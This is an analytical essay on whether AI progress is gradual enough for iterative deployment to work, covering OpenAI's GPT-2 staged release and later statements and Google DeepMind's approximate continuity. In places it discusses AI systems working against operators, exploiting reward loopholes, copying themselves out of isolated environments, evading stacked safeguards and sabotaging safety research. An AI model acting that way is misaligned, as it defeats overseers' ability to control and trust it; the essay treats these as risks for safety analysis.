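# The assumption of gradual progress behind AI developers' iterative deployment

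## What iterative deployment assumes about the pace of progress

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and using experience with each one to make the next one safer. The reasoning is that developers cannot foresee every fault in the laboratory, because people use a model in ways that no tester thought of, so developers need to study what goes wrong after release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles by the company behind ChatGPT, presents deployment as an aid to safety for these reasons.

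AI systems reach the public in separate steps because of how companies build them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a developer trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and deploys it, and after the freeze the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. Lessons from one model therefore reach the next only through people, who have to notice a problem, understand it and change the training or the safeguards. A step here is any move from one system to a more capable one, whether the gain comes from scale, a new training method or new tools around the model. Steps vary in size, but there is always some jump between one system and the next. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay about disagreements among AI safety researchers, points out that nobody builds a continuum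 of AIs and that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was plainly discrete.

The strategy therefore depends on the continuity premise, the assumption that AI progress is gradual enough for people to learn from each system in time for the next.

### The four conditions

Written out in full, the argument for iterative deployment has four conditions.

1. *Recoverability*: each step is small enough that the failures it brings stay recoverable.
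2. *Timing*: the interval between steps is longer than the learning lag, which is the time from a problem's first occurrence to its detection, diagnosis and correction.
3. *Transfer*: lessons from one system carry over to the next.
4. *Response*: the developer acts on the lessons, even when acting means delay or lost revenue.

The argument works only if all of these assumptions hold. Learning quickly doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible, and a developer with years to spare is no safer if it ignores what it finds.

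David Collingridge, who wrote about how societies keep control of new technologies, favoured decisions that people can correct later. *Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) lists the factors that determine how burdensome such correction is: the cost of monitoring, the damage an error does and the time it takes to correct. A chatbot's rude answers are easy to monitor, do little damage and can be corrected quickly. But if a model helps someone release a pathogen, the damage may be severe and no later version of the model can undo it, so trial and error is a poor way to handle such harms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritises advance preparation for harms that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable".

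Small steps help because if each new system is only slightly better than its predecessors, including those used to monitor it, its operators can probably shut it down when it misbehaves. Commenters on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* debate this argument for dealing with problems as they come up. One objects that misaligned systems (systems whose aims differ from those of their operators) could each be too weak to do great damage but still profitable, so companies would keep deploying more of them until their combined power crossed some threshold. The combined effect might then be irrecoverable, even though each step had looked recoverable.

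Developers may also see a failure in one model without learning how to prevent it in the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In the same discussion of *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, one participant expects some AI to try to work against its operators and fail before any AI succeeds, so people will be able to learn from the failed attempt. Another asks which failures would be easy to fix once researchers could reproduce them, and imagines programmers repeatedly patching a bad reward function while the system finds the nearest remaining loophole. A correction can carry over to a stronger system if both systems fail from the same cause, but if it only removes a symptom, the next system may pass the old test and fail somewhere else.

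Slow progress does not guarantee that a developer will respond to what it learns from a release. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes what scholars call Collingridge's dilemma, in which people know too little to control a technology well early in its life. Later they know more, but groups with an interest in keeping the technology obstruct control. Iterative deployment is partly an attempt to avoid this dilemma by gaining the knowledge early, but each release also adds customers and investors with a stake in the next one.

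Developers do sometimes hold back. OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a policy of pacing both development and release. Developers can thus partly choose the interval between steps, and a strong response can make up for bad timing, at least at the company that makes it.

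### Three meanings of "continuous"

Defenders of the continuity premise usually say that AI progress is "continuous". The word has at least three meanings in this debate, and some support the four conditions much more strongly than others.

In one sense, progress is continuous if capability rises smoothly, without sudden jumps, as developers use more computation, data and research effort. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes this kind of continuity, which it calls "approximate continuity", but explicitly assumes nothing about calendar time. The inputs themselves can grow faster and faster, especially once AI does part of the research.

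A formal model makes the point clearer. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), capability F climbs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It climbs at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is the total installed computing power, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, ε measures how strongly research responds to computation, and φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. With ε at one half, four times the research computation only doubles the pace. Capability never jumps in this model. Yet the calibration makes research ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0 for the same computation. A developer with ten months between small steps of equal size at the start would have one month between them at the end, even if its computing power stood still, and the model has computing power doubling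 every six months.

In a second usage, progress is continuous if each new result falls close to an extension of the earlier trend, and a discontinuity is a jump well above that trend. In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies develop, measures the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or a hundred years' worth of progress, in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

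Under this measure, AI Impacts would count no discontinuity if a technology stood still for a century and then made all of the expected progress at once, because the technology would only have caught up with its trend. The step would still be enormous for the people affected. A long pause in AI training could lead to such a step by creating a compute overhang, which is available computing power that nobody has yet used for AI training.

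The trend also depends on what one measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk who expects sudden jumps. He argues that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which quantity to graph. A developer has to plan its next step with the measures it has at the time.

The remaining sense is the everyday one, slow in calendar time. Writers usually discuss this in terms of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and call a takeoff slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. They mark its beginning and end in different ways. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the two capability milestones above. AI Impacts quotes an economic test proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year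 interval before it first doubles within a single year.

People have long confused smooth progress with slow progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* calls growth along a single very steep curve continuous but fast, and reserves "discontinuous" for a sudden switch to a new mode of growth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff would probably take less calendar time than a sharp one, because moderately capable AI would already be speeding up AI research. A sharp jump suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to that research until late. Argument has not done much to narrow the disagreement over whether progress will be smooth or sharp. *Continuity Assumptions* attributes this to deep-seated intuitions, which single observations hardly change.

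### Progress that is on trend and too fast

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and each model scores twice as high as the last on some measure of capability. Each model has its own fault, which appears on the day of release. The developer needs three months to detect each fault, three to diagnose it and three to correct it, so the learning lag is nine months.

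| Month | Score of the new model | Score that the past trend predicts | Newest model whose fault the developer has corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | no trend yet | none |
| 3 | 200 | no trend yet | none |
| 6 | 400 | 400 | none |
| 9 | 800 | 800 | month 0 (score 100) |
| 12 | 1,600 | 1,600 | month 3 (score 200) |
| 15 | 3,200 | 3,200 | month 6 (score 400) |
| 18 | 6,400 | 6,400 | month 9 (score 800) |

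From month 6, every model's score falls exactly on the trend, so the discontinuity is zero each time. But from month 9, each new model scores eight times as high as the newest model whose fault the developer has corrected. In general, if capability doubles every D months and the learning lag is L months, this ratio is 2^(L/D), here 2^(9/3) = 8. If the same scores had arrived two years apart, progress would have been just as continuous, but each correction would have been ready fifteen months before the next release.

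Releasing less often does not solve the problem if development continues at the same pace, because longer intervals between releases also mean larger steps. With one release every nine months, the developer would have barely enough time to learn, but each release would be an eightfold step, and its failures may not be recoverable. If capability grows at a rate r and learning from a release takes time L, the smallest step that leaves time to learn is r × L. The developer can have both enough time to learn and recoverable failures only if that step is no larger than the largest one whose failures people can recover from. In the series, r × L equals three doublings. If people can recover only from the failures of a single doubling, the developer must either learn in three months or lengthen the doubling time to nine.

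The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI security, argues that predictable progress makes regulation comparatively easier to prepare, even when the progress is fast. A developer that sees an eightfold gap coming can also build safeguards ahead of time. But it would then be relying on a forecast, whereas iterative deployment was supposed to supply experience. The core criticism in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that predicting a development doesn't make it harmless.

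### Small gains with large consequences

So far "small" has meant a small increase in capability, but recoverability depends on consequences, and a small increase in capability can have large consequences. For example, a harmful task might have 100 stages, all of which must succeed, with success at each stage independent of the others. A model that completes each stage 95% of the time would finish the whole task in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per stage it would finish in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. An increase of less than five percentage points in reliability per stage would therefore raise the success rate for the whole task from under 1% to 90%.

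Some thresholds are sharper than that. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* gives the nuclear chain reaction as the purest example, because it does not occur until many separate breakthroughs come together. With only some of them, the Manhattan Project would have had "some mostly-useless metal". People disagree about whether AI has such thresholds. If it does, a developer taking small steps would still cross the threshold in one of those steps, and the step before may not have produced any failure to learn from.

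The economy can show the same pattern without any physical threshold. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides output into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part grows faster but starts small, so it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates. Output then changes abruptly even though the technology advanced slowly. Such a takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's test.

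The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI has its impact only when people turn improved methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that there are limits to how fast each stage can happen. If so, even a large jump in capability could have gradual effects. This seems plausible for employment or productivity, which depend on many firms changing how they work. It is less reassuring about harms that need only one user, or one system inside a laboratory, because these can happen before AI is widely adopted. Slow adoption can also delay what developers learn from deployment, because a fault that shows only under heavy use will take longer to appear in their records.

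### Which evidence bears on which condition

The history of technology can show how often progress jumps, and so how likely a step is to be too large to recover from. Benchmark scores and scaling studies, which relate models' performance to computation and data, also provide evidence on this question. Much of the dispute about that evidence concerns emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predicted from the smaller models' scores. Emergent abilities are also a problem for transfer, since nobody could have studied them in earlier systems that lacked them.

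Evidence about timing includes growth models and trends in calendar time, such as the doubling time of the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. This evidence covers the pace of progress but not the learning lag it has to be compared with. Estimating the lag requires a record of deployments and incidents that shows when problems first occurred, were discovered and stopped. That record is also the most direct evidence about transfer and response. It has to include internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own model, including in tests and research, because a model can do harm there before the public has had any chance to find its faults.

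## OpenAI's statements from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI has publicly explained its release decisions since 2019. When it released the language model GPT-2 in stages that year, it published measurements showing what it had learned from each stage. Its later, more general statements about the pace of AI progress are based on much less data.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more than ten times the data. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version and promised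 to discuss the decision again in six months.

OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, so it expected only to limit who did so at first and to gain time for discussion. In May it adopted what it called staged release, in which it would release a family of models gradually and allow time after each stage to study the effects.

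| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears of misuse, with no record of use yet |
| May | 355 million | More risk of misuse than the smallest version, but much less than the full one |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real newspaper articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and no strong evidence of misuse |

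ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported that the last stage, the release of the full model, came on 5 November. In a Cornell University survey, people had rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. Each version had about twice as many parameters as the one before, but the last doubling added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous one. OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

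The continuity premise needs this kind of evidence, which measures how much more the next system can do on a scale related to the feared harm. But the scale was narrow, because readers' ratings don't capture how much work it takes to get a usable text out of the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, so OpenAI knew of a harmful use when it released the full model. It had not seen anyone misusing the model, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

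Nine months was too short to solve at least one of the problems OpenAI had found, detecting machine-written text. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If a website checked a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, with a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would catch 9,500 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones.

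OpenAI could not have extended the interval indefinitely either. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger language models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an example of a much shorter interval. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model's weights (its trained parameters) leaked 12 days later. Serious research on social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

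### What OpenAI wanted and what it expected in 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The post is an early general statement of the case for iterative deployment, but its discussion of the pace of progress mostly describes the pace OpenAI would prefer.

OpenAI preferred a gradual transition to AGI to a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. It also wanted to deploy weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations, in which a developer has no chance to correct a first mistake. These reasons for wanting gradual progress would hold even if progress turned out to be sudden.

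OpenAI's predictions were more mixed. It thought progress would probably continue beyond the first AGI, possibly at the rate of the previous decade for a long time, but that it could also stall. It also said that AI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly.

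On that forecast, iterative deployment would work best early on and worst at the end, when systems are most powerful. If progress became five times as fast and the learning lag stayed the same, the smallest step that leaves time to learn would be five times as large. In the final stages, developers would have to rely on lessons from much weaker systems, so the strategy would depend heavily on whether those lessons transfer to stronger ones.

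OpenAI expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, so it did not expect progress to stay slow enough by itself. It suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

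As evidence, OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without experience difficult. That is a good reason to learn from real systems, but also a reason to doubt forecasts of a gradual transition. OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and it cited the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of more steerable models. Both points suggest that developers learn from capable models, but neither shows that they have to release a model to the public to learn from it, or that the next model will arrive late enough for the lessons to help.

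### The "continuous" view of March 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The 2023 post had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", but the 2025 post describes the progression in terms of usefulness instead.

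A better interface can make an unchanged model far more useful, and a model can acquire a dangerous skill that hardly any customer wants. Evidence that usefulness has grown smoothly is therefore only weak evidence that the capabilities that matter most for safety have done the same.

OpenAI argues that if AGI arrives through a series of similar systems, developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. Deployment produces those lessons, so in this view it "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI contrasts this with AGI arriving in one jump, in which case today's systems would reveal little about it and developers could only practise by treating weak systems with great caution.

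OpenAI's main empirical support for the assumption is its remark that AI models "have been growing in usefulness steadily over the years". It gives no measure, dates or figures. "Steadily" could mean equal gains each year or a regular doubling, which can leave a developer permanently behind, as in the hypothetical series of releases every three months. The remark also describes past models, while the argument depends on the next systems following the same pattern.

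In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. A possible example is chain-of-thought models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI describes them as a "new paradigm" that it is still learning to make safe.

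Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, names GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible discontinuities. He is interested in "phase changes", after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He bases his list on how large the changes felt and doesn't show that a particular safeguard failed at any of these points. But his definition addresses whether safeguards carry over to the next model more directly than a comparison with past trends does, because safeguards that worked on one model can fail on its successor even when the successor is exactly on trend.

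Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for present systems, as long as developers also use it to work out when to stop. He disputes OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI says that people who expected sudden progress judged the release harmful, while those who expected continuous progress judged it instructive. Mowshowitz thinks it mattered mainly because it set off a surge of use and investment and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. This exposes a gap in OpenAI's argument, because a release that attracts money and competitors can shorten the time to the next step while the developer is still learning from the last one.

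OpenAI attaches several caveats to its view. It calls lessons from earlier models "not definitive", warns against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned systems by default, and says it is open to being wrong about how progress will unfold. It also foresees models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits. It might then test such models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI developed instead of the AI itself. These restrictions would make failures easier to contain, but OpenAI would learn less about how the wider public uses a model.

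### Two versions of the passage on GPT-2

OpenAI uses GPT-2 as its example of how it acted under the older, discontinuous view. The current page says that in a discontinuous world, safety lessons come from treating AI systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that OpenAI "initially" didn't release GPT-2. Mowshowitz quotes a different text, in which the discontinuous view leads to treating such systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and the word "initially" doesn't appear.

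The version that Mowshowitz quotes probably came first. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the passage on 5 March 2025 and asked for evidence that the caution had been "disproportionate". TechCrunch covered his criticism the next day in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, but quoted OpenAI's page as saying "outsized caution". Mowshowitz reproduces whole sentences containing "disproportionate", so Brundage probably didn't make the word up. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI edited the page around the time of the criticism, though only an archived copy or a statement from the company could confirm this.

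The edit changes the meaning. "Disproportionate" implies that OpenAI's caution was a mistake, while "outsized" leaves open that the caution was worthwhile as practice. "Initially" corrects the history, because OpenAI released the full model within nine months. Both versions attribute the caution to a belief in sudden progress.

### Brundage's objection

Brundage worked on the GPT-2 release and said it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and he said none of this depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also defended the caution as reasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time, even though an immediate release would probably have been fine.

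The documents from 2019 support his claim about the motive. OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because synthetic text could be misused, and its announcement contains nothing about a sudden arrival of AGI. OpenAI treated the release partly as practice. In February it called the decision an experiment, and in November it said it hoped the full process would be a useful test case for developers of future powerful models. But in August it had said it expected more trouble because the problems of large models would grow over time, and someone who expects gradual progress could practise for that reason.

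"100% consistent" is nevertheless a slight overstatement. Iterative deployment in the later sense includes using experience with one model to improve its successor. OpenAI had already trained the full GPT-2 before the first stage, so the lessons could change its decision to release the next version but could not make that version safer by changing its training. Each stage was also irreversible, because OpenAI published the weights and could not recall downloaded copies.

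Whether the caution was warranted is harder to settle. Critics in 2019 called the danger exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse over nine months, which supports the critics' estimate of the harm. But this does not show that OpenAI could have known it in February, and much of the evidence came from the smaller versions, which people could study first because OpenAI was cautious. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later became less comfortable with such decisions. In 2024, in remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he said that justifying present policy by imagined future risks is a big problem, because the scale and severity of those risks are so hard to predict.

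Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was preparing to put the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, treating those concerns as alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Elsewhere on its March 2025 page, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it aims to develop safeguards early, even for risks that aren't currently causing harm. This is a fair reply, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much evidence would be enough to delay a release, so Brundage's worry remains reasonable.

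### Centuries of change in a few years

The response to OpenAI in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's single-author series questions OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The response argues that "continuous" is an odd word for this if it means that progress follows past trends, since such a transformation would depend on new processes such as AI improving itself. If the word means slow and gradual, the response argues, centuries of change in a few years would be the opposite.

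OpenAI has a partial answer to this objection, because its 2025 page gives a date only for the start of the transformation. If as much change as has occurred in the roughly five centuries since the 1500s took fifty years, change would be about ten times as fast as the historical average. If it took five years, change would be about a hundred times as fast. The page is compatible with either pace. OpenAI forecast a fast final stage in its 2023 post, so the objection is stronger against its statements taken together than against the 2025 page alone.

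OpenAI may also be using "continuous" in a sense that avoids the dilemma. It contrasts a series of systems with a single moment of transformation, and a series can be very fast without containing such a moment. This reading makes OpenAI's position consistent, but the safety argument remains unsupported because OpenAI doesn't estimate the interval between systems or the time it needs to learn from one.

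The best remaining defence in OpenAI's text is that OpenAI doesn't rely on learning alone but also stacks several safeguards, all of which would have to fail before an incident occurs. This could protect against a step that turns out to be larger than expected. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. Mowshowitz objects that a model able to evade one safeguard will often be able to evade the others for the same reason. If their failures coincided completely, one attack in ten would get through, the same as with a single safeguard. Stacking safeguards therefore protects least if a new model gains a general ability to evade oversight, which is also when lessons from older models would be least useful.

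### What the November 2025 post adds

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, gives figures for the pace of progress, unlike either of the earlier general statements. OpenAI wrote that AI in software engineering had gone "in just a few years" from doing tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour. It expected that systems would "soon" be able to do tasks that take days or weeks.

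These figures allow only a rough calculation. If task length grew from five seconds to one hour in four years, it grew 720-fold, which is about nine and a half doublings, or one every five months. With a learning lag of nine months, a developer's newest model would handle tasks about three and a half times as long as the newest model whose faults it had corrected. OpenAI's evidence can therefore show perfectly smooth progress and still raise doubts about whether developers would learn from deployment in time.

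OpenAI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen about fortyfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 60 cents in two. During a nine-month learning lag, the cost would fall about sixteenfold. A dangerous capability that few people could afford at first might therefore become cheap before a developer had learned to control it, even if the developer released nothing new.

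OpenAI gives better support for gradual effects on society than for gradual gains in capability. It says that when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, not much about the world changed. It expects daily life to remain surprisingly constant over the next few years. But it also calls the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". If that is right, ordinary use leaves many capabilities untried, and developers can learn little about them from a lack of publicly reported problems.

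In the post, OpenAI also moves away from a single view of the future. It describes one school of thought in which AI develops like earlier technologies and society has a chance to adapt, and another in which superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen, and it makes recommendations for both. For the second, it expects ordinary regulation to achieve little and proposes close coordination with several governments. It adds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them, and that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its own work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but neither it nor Anthropic stopped development.

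## What Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers say

Google DeepMind defines its assumption of gradual progress more precisely than OpenAI does, and explains which surprises its safety plan could tolerate. Anthropic has argued less directly that progress is gradual. Instead, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it used an assumption about the size of steps in progress to set a timetable for testing its models. It later found the tests less conclusive than it had hoped.

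### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines approximate continuity as the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data. Because the definition covers only general capabilities, a model could suddenly become good at one task without contradicting it. The assumption would also still be true if a company trained its next model with a thousand times the computation of the last one and the new model was enormously more capable. Approximate continuity therefore helps only developers who increase their inputs in modest steps.

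To show why it needs the assumption, Google DeepMind considers an extreme case in which developers go in one step from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. If capabilities rise smoothly, however, a developer can test its safety methods as it goes and discover which of its beliefs stop being true for stronger models. Its methods only have to cover the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, rather than those of arbitrarily capable systems. For example, a company could improve its detection of misuse before its models become better at cyberattacks, or strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs models before any model can copy itself out of them.

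Google DeepMind's plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work. The company considers it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030.

Releases have a more limited role in this plan than in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind relies mainly on foresight, and uses approximate continuity to justify extrapolating from present trends. To extrapolate correctly, the company has to know what current models can do, and it considers iterative deployment especially valuable for this because users are likely to discover capabilities it missed. But it does not propose to learn about severe harms by waiting for them to happen. The plan still requires the company to hear about a dangerous capability before someone uses it to do serious damage, and a user who discovers one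 may have good reason to keep quiet.

### Which surprises the plan can tolerate

Google DeepMind's approach doesn't require progress to be perfectly predictable. A company can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but doing so repeatedly would be expensive, and less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. If progress were unpredictable enough, adequate protection would become unaffordable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore sets three conditions on sudden improvements.

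1. *Not too large*: a model does not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump. The harms that concern Google DeepMind most involve complex plans, which require reliable performance.
2. *Not too frequent*: surprises are rare enough for the company to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
3. *Not too general*: the improvement is confined to a narrow capability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do in real life.

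Whether a jump is too large depends on how one divides the task. In the earlier example of a harmful task with 100 stages, small gains in the reliability of each stage turned almost certain failure into likely success. An evaluator who tested only the separate stages would see a small improvement and miss the kind of jump in the whole task that Google DeepMind wants to rule out. A developer therefore has to test the individual skills and also the complete plan, which is difficult when the plan is to build a weapon.

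The condition about generality has a weakness that grows as models improve. A model that suddenly becomes excellent at one part of an attack can do little with that skill while it remains poor at the other parts. But as models improve in general, they lack fewer of the necessary skills. Eventually a model may lack only one skill for some harmful task, and a jump in that skill alone would be enough. A human accomplice could also supply what the model lacks.

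Google DeepMind does not say how many surprises would be too many, though the number presumably depends on the resources a developer has to respond. The condition about size is easier to check, because elsewhere in the paper Google DeepMind treats a rise from chance performance to over 90% as the sort of jump that would let the most serious risks take it by surprise.

### Acceleration and the missing calendar

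Approximate continuity doesn't limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time, and Google DeepMind finds it plausible, partly on the basis of economic growth models, that AI will automate research and so speed up its own development. In a footnote, it adds that sufficiently drastic acceleration would have similar implications to a jump and would count as one. But this applies only to acceleration relative to the inputs. Approximate continuity would still hold if capability doubled every week because a million automated researchers were working on it, but not if it doubled every week with the same researchers and computers.

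The paper applies this reasoning to AI that can do machine-learning research at an expert level. Google DeepMind sees a significant chance that such AI would cause a large jump in capability relative to calendar time, but treats the extra automated research as an increase in inputs. It expects that AI would by then also have to do much of the safety planning and monitoring. It argues that plotting capability against the amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for the jump would make the jump look more like a continuation of the trend.

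In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a 2025 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked how people could use an iterative method under these conditions. A person needs time to run an experiment, think about the result and build a safeguard. Filan imagined Google DeepMind needing a new round of safeguards every three days, which its staff might just manage, and then every day and a half, which they would not.

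Samuel Albanie, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who worked mainly on the paper's section on assumptions, told Filan that the company would keep projecting its safety margins forward and repeat its checks at shorter and shorter intervals. He also said that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work, and called their role "fairly foundational" if things moved quickly. Development would have to stop, he said, if the company could not become confident enough that this arrangement was safe, and he thought it highly plausible that this would hold up progress.

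His answers make the position coherent, but in a fast transition the plan now depends on either trustworthy AI to do the learning or a company willing to stop.

Google DeepMind hopes that each aligned AI system will help to align its successor, a process it calls bootstrapping, but it acknowledges a serious difficulty with relying on AI in this way. Its second line of defence against misaligned systems, monitoring and restrictions on access, aims only to prevent severe harm. Those measures can't make a misaligned system try its best at safety research, and sabotage of that research could be hard to detect. Developers would therefore need to align the first automated researchers before the acceleration began, while people were still doing most of the work.

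More thinking doesn't speed up every kind of learning, either. A company can analyse a laboratory trial faster with AI, but the trial still has to run, and users still need time to come across a model's faults. If capability research speeds up more than these sources of evidence do, the gap between them will widen even if every automated researcher is trustworthy.

### Four supporting claims and their exceptions

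Google DeepMind supports approximate continuity with four claims.

1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve.
2. General AI capabilities, measured by sufficiently broad benchmarks, have tended not to jump suddenly under ordinary scaling.
3. Models sometimes improve unpredictably on narrow tasks, but they almost never go from chance performance to over 90% in one increase of scale.
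4. Specific proposals for how future AI might make a sudden jump seem unlikely to be right.

Google DeepMind considers this support "relatively robust". The first three claims are about the past, so they apply to future systems only as far as those systems resemble earlier ones. The fourth is about how the future might differ, and it is based more on argument than measurement. The objection Google DeepMind finds most compelling is that reaching some level of coherent reasoning might unlock several new abilities at once. The company replies that other fields also have thresholds, yet discontinuous progress in them is rare.

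*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also states several exceptions. Google DeepMind says it would have to rethink its whole approach if a new paradigm replaced the current way of building AI. It also doesn't rule out that a radically different training method within the current paradigm could start well above the existing trend, though it considers this unlikely.

Another exception involves no new model. People can often get more out of an existing model with better prompts, additional training or software that lets it use tools. A company that develops such a technique can choose when to release it, but someone outside the company might discover one that works through ordinary customer access. Users would then suddenly have capabilities that nobody had tested for safety. Google DeepMind calls this "potentially destabilizing". It is a particular problem for the timing condition,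 because the developer would not have chosen when the step happened and might learn of it after its users did.

### Anthropic's warning about reassuring evidence

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes both predictable and unpredictable progress. It attributes predictable improvement to more data, more computation and better algorithms, and points to scaling laws that several of Anthropic's founders helped to develop in 2019. But it also says that the differences in kind between large and small models include "sudden, unpredictable changes". The two statements are compatible if average performance rises smoothly while particular abilities appear without warning.

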